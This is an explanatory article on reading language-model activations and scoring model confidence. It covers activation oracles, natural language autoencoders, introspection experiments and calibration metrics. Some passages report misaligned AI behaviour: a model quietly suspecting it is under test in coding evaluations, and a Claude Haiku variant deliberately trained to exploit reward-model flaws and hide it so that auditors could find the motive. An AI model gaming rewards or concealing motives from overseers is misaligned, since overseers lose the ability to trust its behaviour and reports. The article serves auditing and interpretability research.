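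Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers, and they mostly take those answers from the text that produced the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. It would then tell the lender little more than a careful reading of the file would. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

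The question itself can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions to their own oracles, scores rose or fell by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is right, so it is little help in spotting such errors.

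### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation without being asked a particular question. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one token, usually from a layer somewhat past the middle.
2. The *verbalizer* receives *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
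3. The *reconstructor* reads only *z* and tries to produce the original list of numbers.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\Bigl[\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$:

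$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The fraction is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7.

Without further training, a copy of the model can't interpret an activation inserted in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first showed Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This training brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4.

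In the second stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The reconstructor trains at the same time. The fraction ended up between 0.6 and 0.8. Neither stage rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation truthfully. The second stage doesn't directly reward readable text either, although a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

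### Editing a rhyme

One way to test a description is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break, before Claude started the second line, mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme.

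The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two results, and added it to Claude's activation at the line break. When the scaling was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

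The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoided this problem. Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did when the activation was pushed in a random direction, even though the edit had not mentioned odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something Claude was using. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Claude's public interface.

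### Accurate reconstruction, false text

The descriptions contain many false details. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Another description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but there is no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

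*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the applicant is a dentist" whenever a file contains missed payments. If the reconstructor learns to associate this phrase with missed payments, it can reproduce the activation perfectly even when the sentence is false.

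A good match proves little about the quality of a description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an early autoencoder by Chalnev were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

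Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one specific claim at a time in its descriptions of activations and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The autoencoder seems to have relied on the gist of the text. Dingeto also found that many of the specific facts were missing from the activations themselves.

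Dingeto also built small artificial models in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes like the one about the dentist, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. An independently trained reconstructor relied much less on the false statements but still used the true ones.

It is unclear how common such codes are in large models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French only slightly reduced the fraction of variance explained, which they treat as evidence against hidden codes. This result makes a code based on word choice or spelling unlikely, but it does not rule out codes of Dingeto's kind. A false sentence about a dentist would still be false in French, and the reconstructor might still be able to decode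 it.

A short final training stage can reduce some of these errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a stage in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

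Dingeto instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time in the artificial models, but only 44% to 46% of the time in a real, though very small, language model with 160 million parameters.

### What the descriptions are good for

Even unreliable descriptions can suggest what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if Claude had taken the user for a Russian speaker. So the researchers looked for training examples that might explain this, and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

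They can also reveal things the model's own text leaves out. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, it found signs in 16% of cases that Claude thought it was being tested, though Claude never said so. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was under 1%. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as we would expect if the descriptions were picking up real suspicion. But the 16% figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sampled, and it doesn't measure how strongly Claude suspected a test.

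Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions may partly reflect information it inherited from that model instead of what it read from the activations. Such descriptions would still help an auditor, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that they are faithful.

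Bazzani and Mossing tested autoencoders for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks with known answers. Qwen had to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blog's author or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read the verbalizer's descriptions than when it read the text itself. So the descriptions contained information that Qwen had but could not normally report.

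Their hint test was less encouraging. They gave Qwen 30 questions with a black square next to the right option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge tried to determine the same thing from the verbalizer's description. The judge's results stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the autoencoder helped much. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

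This is a serious limitation in the loan example, because the applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision. The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. More training does not always help. Bazzani and Mossing found that some abilities declined after the early stages of training even though reconstruction kept improving.

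### Can models report on their own states?

If models could report accurately on their own activations, researchers would have less need for a separate system to read them. Researchers have found three main kinds of evidence that models can do this.

The first comes from predicting behaviour. As Singh and colleagues report, Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than another model with the same information did.

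Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe preferences that training had given them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses the same method. In one of its examples, a model learns to choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa from many pairs of machines, each labeled with the one he would choose. His choices follow random weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers never show the model these weights, and it can't work them out from common sense because they are random. They then ask the model for the weights in a new conversation. Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report such weights accurately, but noted that the models might be recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing a decision as it happened.

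Lindsey (2025) added a pattern representing a concept to Claude's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Sometimes it did, and occasionally it named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues replied that such results do not establish introspection in a strong sense, which they argue requires two conditions:

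- **Privileged access.** The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation.** The report must come from a representation *of* the model's own state, not just from the state itself.

Binder's result may satisfy only the first condition, since a model can predict its own answer just by producing it. Lindsey's experiment also satisfies the first, since the injection isn't in the text. But Singh and colleagues note that a simple rule could report "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large, which would detect injections without monitoring anything that could be called thought.

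To test whether models recognize an injection or merely something odd, they added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. They could not test Lindsey's version of Claude, so they used open-weight models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had. But these models also often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. Even when given a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated, the models could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection.

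This doesn't show that the models cannot introspect. A person can notice feeling strange without knowing the cause, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system that does monitor itself might also be unable to tell where a change came from. They conclude that detecting an injection is not enough evidence of self-monitoring.

Ferrara found no such ability in eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. Across more than 78,000 measurements, the models did no better than chance at saying whether their computation had been altered. Their activations contained this information, since simple classifiers that read them were right 95.8% of the time for one model and 75% for another. A model trained to report these changes got all 200 test cases right. Singh and colleagues found sensitivity to injections in larger models, so size may explain part of the difference, but the two studies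 also used different procedures.

Even a correct report may require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which one. In the most favourable set-up, the fully trained OLMo 3 32B model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time before the model had received any training. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, and a model that can report it may still be unable to explain its decisions, such as why it refused someone a loan.

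### Training models to explain themselves

A lender needs explanations that match the model's behaviour, and that keep matching it after further training changes that behaviour, whether or not they count as introspection. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether explanations do this.

Researchers asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and recorded both answers. They then trained the model to predict how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The training answers described the original model's behaviour. A second part of the training discouraged changes to that behaviour, but some of it changed anyway.

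Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so it learned to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. After training, it answers B in both cases. If it had memorized its training answers, it would still say that removing the hint changes the answer. But when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests.

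The result also held for behaviour the model learned separately. The researchers trained it to answer nonsense questions without showing it any explanations of those answers. It then explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of these questions and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions.

Changes to activations that altered the model's answers also tended to alter its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. For a model trained without the restraint on its behaviour, the correlation was 0.53, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own. The method also failed when too few of the training explanations fitted the model's current behaviour; in one experiment, 70% was enough but 60% was not. But explanations taken from a Llama model still produced the effect, even though they agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Accuracy fell from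 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues also found evidence against their own account when they varied the learning rate, so the conditions for success are not fully understood.

Each model learned to explain the effect of one kind of cue, and the question named that cue. A lender could similarly train its model to report whether the manager's opinion had an effect. The study gives no reason to expect that the model would then report, unprompted, the influence of something the lender had not asked about, such as religion.

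### Looking for signs of an accurate report

Atkinson and colleagues looked for differences inside the model between accurate and inaccurate self-reports. They trained Qwen3 32B on the choices of 100 invented characters, without ever training it to report their preferences, and compared two stages of training:

| Training step | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of reports with actual choices |
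|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the first stage, the model already chose well but could not accurately report how it was choosing. Its reports became accurate much later. By then the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network, where the parts of the model that put information into words could perhaps use them. An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 supports this idea. The model did not learn to report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

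They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, so that both models chose well but only one reported accurately. Using integrated gradients, they measured which newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the patterns are identical. Researchers can calculate this overlap without understanding the report.

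The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method is better at distinguishing groups of models than individual models. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence that a model's report is accurate, but a low score as only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. They have shown this only for simple preferences between products, so a lender could not yet use the method to check a model's reasons for refusing a loan.

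## Where a confidence figure comes from and how it is scored

Anyone with an answer key can check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, which is easier than checking its reasons. But they first have to decide what counts as its confidence. The lender's scoring model outputs a probability, which is the one obvious figure to check, but a language model outputs text, and software can attach a confidence figure to it in at least five ways.

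Suppose the refused applicant asks a chatbot how long a missed payment stays on a credit report, and it answers "seven years". With invented figures, the five might look like this:

| Source | What the software does | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability of each token in "seven years" and averages them | 0.76 |
| Probability of "True" | Shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True" | 0.70 |
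| Written confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | 0.95 |
| Agreement | Asks the question ten times and counts the answers that mean "seven years" | 0.60 |
| Probe | Feeds the model's activations to a small classifier trained on earlier questions | 0.80 |

The figures conflict because they measure different things. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three of these sources on five small Qwen2.5 models. Agreement and probes were moderately correlated in most tests, but written confidence barely correlated with either (about 0.09).

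### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "seven" has a probability of 0.60 and "years" then has 0.96, the product is 0.58. Since long answers have tiny products, researchers often use the geometric mean instead:

$$c=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. For "seven years" the result is 0.76.

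This figure measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. As Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but split the probability between them. They avoided this by listing the options and having the model answer with a letter. In that format, their largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made its calibration much worse.

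The text before the answer also affects the confidence figure. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of answers from five open-weight models, keeping the answers fixed and changing the prompt. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers also changed. The chance that a right answer had a higher figure than a wrong one (AUROC) rose from 0.57 to 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A cut-off chosen under one prompt may therefore be useless under another.

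### The probability of "True"

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a measure called P(True). To compute it, software shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to each reply. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", does the same for "False", and compares the totals.

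P(True) doesn't directly penalise an answer for unusual wording, but the model is judging an answer that was already likely enough for it to generate. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. It improved when they added examples or when they showed the model several of its other answers to the same question.

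### Numbers and words the model writes

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) says that most deployed models do not reveal their token probabilities, so users have to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The software picks that number token by token, like the rest of the answer. Nothing in this process forces "95" to match the probability of "seven years" or the share of such answers that are right. The software might pick "95" when that token has a probability of only 0.40, and "80" the next time.

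Models also state some confidence figures more often than others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to mathematics questions from three models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

A written number can still contain information. Kumaran and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence at the line break just after the answer, before it processes the request for a rating. When they replaced the activation at that point with one from a question on which the model had reported low confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations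 at the line break explained 38%, so the model doesn't simply convert its token probabilities into a rating. But those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

A model's stated confidence also depends on the format it is asked to use. Ghosh and colleagues tested three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing scored zero. The correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed on 27% of those questions. This is inconsistent, because at 90% confidence the expected score for answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points, compared with zero for passing.

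These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Rewording the request changed the confidence by only 4 to 8 percentage points on average, but this still moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% cut-off.

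The software that reads a model's stated confidence can also distort it. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, the software records a confidence of 0.5 if it can't find a number in the reply. A 0.5 in its data may therefore mean either that the model was unsure or that the software found no number.

Models often express doubt in words instead, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain, but". To score these hedges, researchers have to turn them into numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defined "likely" as 60% to 70% and "almost certain" as 90% to 100%. Someone using a chatbot doesn't see that scale, so they may trust an answer too much or too little. For example, if answers marked "likely" are right 65% of the time, a reader who takes the word to mean 80% will trust them too much.

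Ghosh and colleagues switched to a fixed scale because giving each word the accuracy of the answers it accompanied would make the words well calibrated by construction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that hedging every answer is useless, because the hedges then don't distinguish one answer from another.

### Agreement among repeated answers

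If a model gives a different answer each time, it probably doesn't know the right one. Counting identical answers is a crude way to measure this, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count meanings instead:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
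2. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The software estimates the probability *p(c)* of each group *c* from token probabilities, or simply from the share of answers in the group.
4. It computes the *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the answers are spread across meanings:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and grows as the answers spread across more meanings. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, the semantic entropy of those answers was ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible with three answers. If it had given the same wrong date three times, the entropy would have been 0.

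Agreement between repeated answers misses mistakes that a model makes consistently, which is its main weakness. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions. Meyer and colleagues found that all three repeated answers supported the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

The grouping can also be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British television service had launched, and their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings, so it wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows that such errors can affect how accurately anyone can estimate the entropy, even if the error rates of the judge that groups the answers are known.

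Researchers disagree about whether agreement beats methods that need less computation. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.70 for P(True). In Meyer and colleagues' study, written confidence scored 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, well above agreement at 0.77 and 0.79. But this study used newer models, only three repeated answers, and text matching instead of grouping by meaning. Its figures are also imprecise because one model made nine errors and the other eight. On 50 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, but written confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. All the differences in that paper were within the margin of error.

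### Probes trained on activations

To build a probe, researchers collect a model's activations on many questions, label each question by whether the model answered correctly, and train a small classifier to predict the label. The probe then estimates the probability that the model answers a new question correctly. It can do this before the model has written anything, so software can send a difficult question to a stronger model.

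A probe that runs this early can't take account of later reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested probes on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at different levels of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still in the activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied probes to the reasoning itself, using a model trained to forecast events. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's written confidence.

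Probes may not work on questions unlike those in their training data. Kadavath and colleagues added an output much like a probe to a model and trained the model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. When trained only on trivia, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a passage-completion task.

A probe may also just be detecting that a question is difficult. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 sets of results on factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question predicted this at least as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where the probe was useful.

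Whether a probe is worth the effort depends on the alternative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where small models' written confidence was close to chance. But in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), token probabilities beat probes in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give users.

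### Three scores for the same 100 answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of them are right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence into bins. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

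$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The answers at 90% were right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The answers at 60% were right 60% of the time, so they have no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

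$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2=\frac{45(0.1)^2+15(0.9)^2+24(0.4)^2+16(0.6)^2}{100}=0.222$$

Lower is better. The 15 wrong answers at 90% account for more than half of the total.

*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination of confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence, *c*<sup>+</sup>, than a randomly chosen wrong one, *c*<sup>−</sup>, with ties counting as half:

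$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c^+>c^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(c^+=c^-)$$

The 69 right and 31 wrong answers form 2,139 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,059. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58.

Now compare two other systems that give exactly the same answers but report different confidence:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
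|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% every time | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 75% or 60% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

The system that gives 69% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than the original, but its figure doesn't show which answers to doubt. The last system replaces 90% with 75%, which removes the overconfidence and keeps the distinction between the two groups. It has the best Brier score because that score measures both calibration and discrimination.

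Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. On 842 questions, written confidence had a lower ECE than agreement (0.033 against 0.068), mostly because its calibrated values stayed close to the models' average accuracy. But agreement was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.048, but its confidence is no more useful for finding errors than a constant 69% would be. Comparing Brier scores is therefore most informative when the systems have answered the same questions with similar accuracy.

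### Why the Brier score rewards honest reporting

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the model states *q*. Its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The model can't change the first term by stating a different number. The second term is 0 only when *q* equals *p*, so the best policy is to state the true probability. A score with this property is a *strictly proper scoring rule*.

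Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper scoring rules. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the score would favor overstating confidence. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either, since a system can bring it to 0 by always stating its overall accuracy.

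The Brier score also gives a baseline for guessing. Someone who picks at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this baseline in *Confidence Bench*, a test of stated confidence. Some models that often answer correctly score worse than this baseline.

### Bins, answer keys and long answers

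ECE can change when researchers draw the bins differently. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 82% confidence and gets 46 right, then gives 50 at 88% and gets 39 right. If one bin covers 80% to 90%, both the average confidence and the accuracy are 85%, so the ECE is 0. If a boundary at 85% splits the bin, the ECE is 0.10. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, written confidence and probes had nearly the same ECE with 10 bins (0.033 and 0.034), but probes looked clearly worse with 15 (0.037 and 0.050). The Brier score and AUROC do not use bins.

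All three scores depend on knowing which answers are right. The automatic marking in Meyer and colleagues' study rejected "Hazell" because the answer key listed "James Hazell". Correcting such mistakes and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%. When a right answer given with high confidence is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident.

Long answers are harder to score because they can mix true and false claims. If a letter contains five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. A single confidence of 90% for the letter could mean that each claim has a 90% chance of being right, or that the whole letter does.

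Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 separate claims. They had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, collected three new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropy across the questions. Regenerating each sentence and comparing the results wouldn't have worked, because the model might write about the person's family one time and their job the next. The question-based method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

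Someone still has to establish which claims are false. Meyer and colleagues had Claude check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia. It marked 20 as contradicted, but a manual check found that only 5 were. DeepSeek had given those 5 claims an average confidence of 83%, compared with 92% for the supported ones.

### Missing knowledge or several good answers

A low confidence figure doesn't show why the model is unsure. Suppose the chatbot answers "seven years" six times out of ten and "six years" the other four. It may not know the rule, or both answers could be right, because missed payments generally stay on a credit report for seven years in the United States and six in the United Kingdom, and the applicant didn't say where she lives.

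Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from the question itself *aleatoric*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard calibration scores don't distinguish between them. Neither does semantic entropy. A model asked for any non-prime number between 2 and 100 could give ten different correct answers, which would raise its semantic entropy even if it wasn't missing any knowledge.

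A test can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with knowledge it lacks. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a similar example, in which a model asked for a composite number picks a number between 1 and 100 at random and is right about 75% of the time. Someone who only counted right answers would conclude that the model probably knows what a composite number is.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend looking up information when the model lacks it and abstaining when the question is ambiguous. Asking the applicant which country she means would be more useful to her than abstaining. The software could also add "in the United States" to the question and collect ten new answers. If all ten are "seven years", the earlier answers probably differed because the question didn't name a country. If the new answers still vary, the model probably lacks the information.

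## How well calibrated current models are, and what improves them

How reliable a chatbot's stated confidence is depends on the model and, to a surprising extent, on how hard the questions are. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models can't learn the answers in training. The questions cover physical scenes, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right.

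Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

That baseline is a little harsh, because a random guesser is usually wrong and admits it. Another comparison is with the score each model would have had if it had stated its own average accuracy every time, which is its accuracy multiplied by its error rate:

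| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

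Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the honest guesser, but its confidence was still better than giving the same figure for every question, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was not. The volunteer's confidence improved on a constant figure by more than any model's. But the volunteer was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better calibrated. For example, Flash-Lite, which was one of Google's most recent models, put nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. Its score (lower is better) was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The test did not include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

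### Too sure on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

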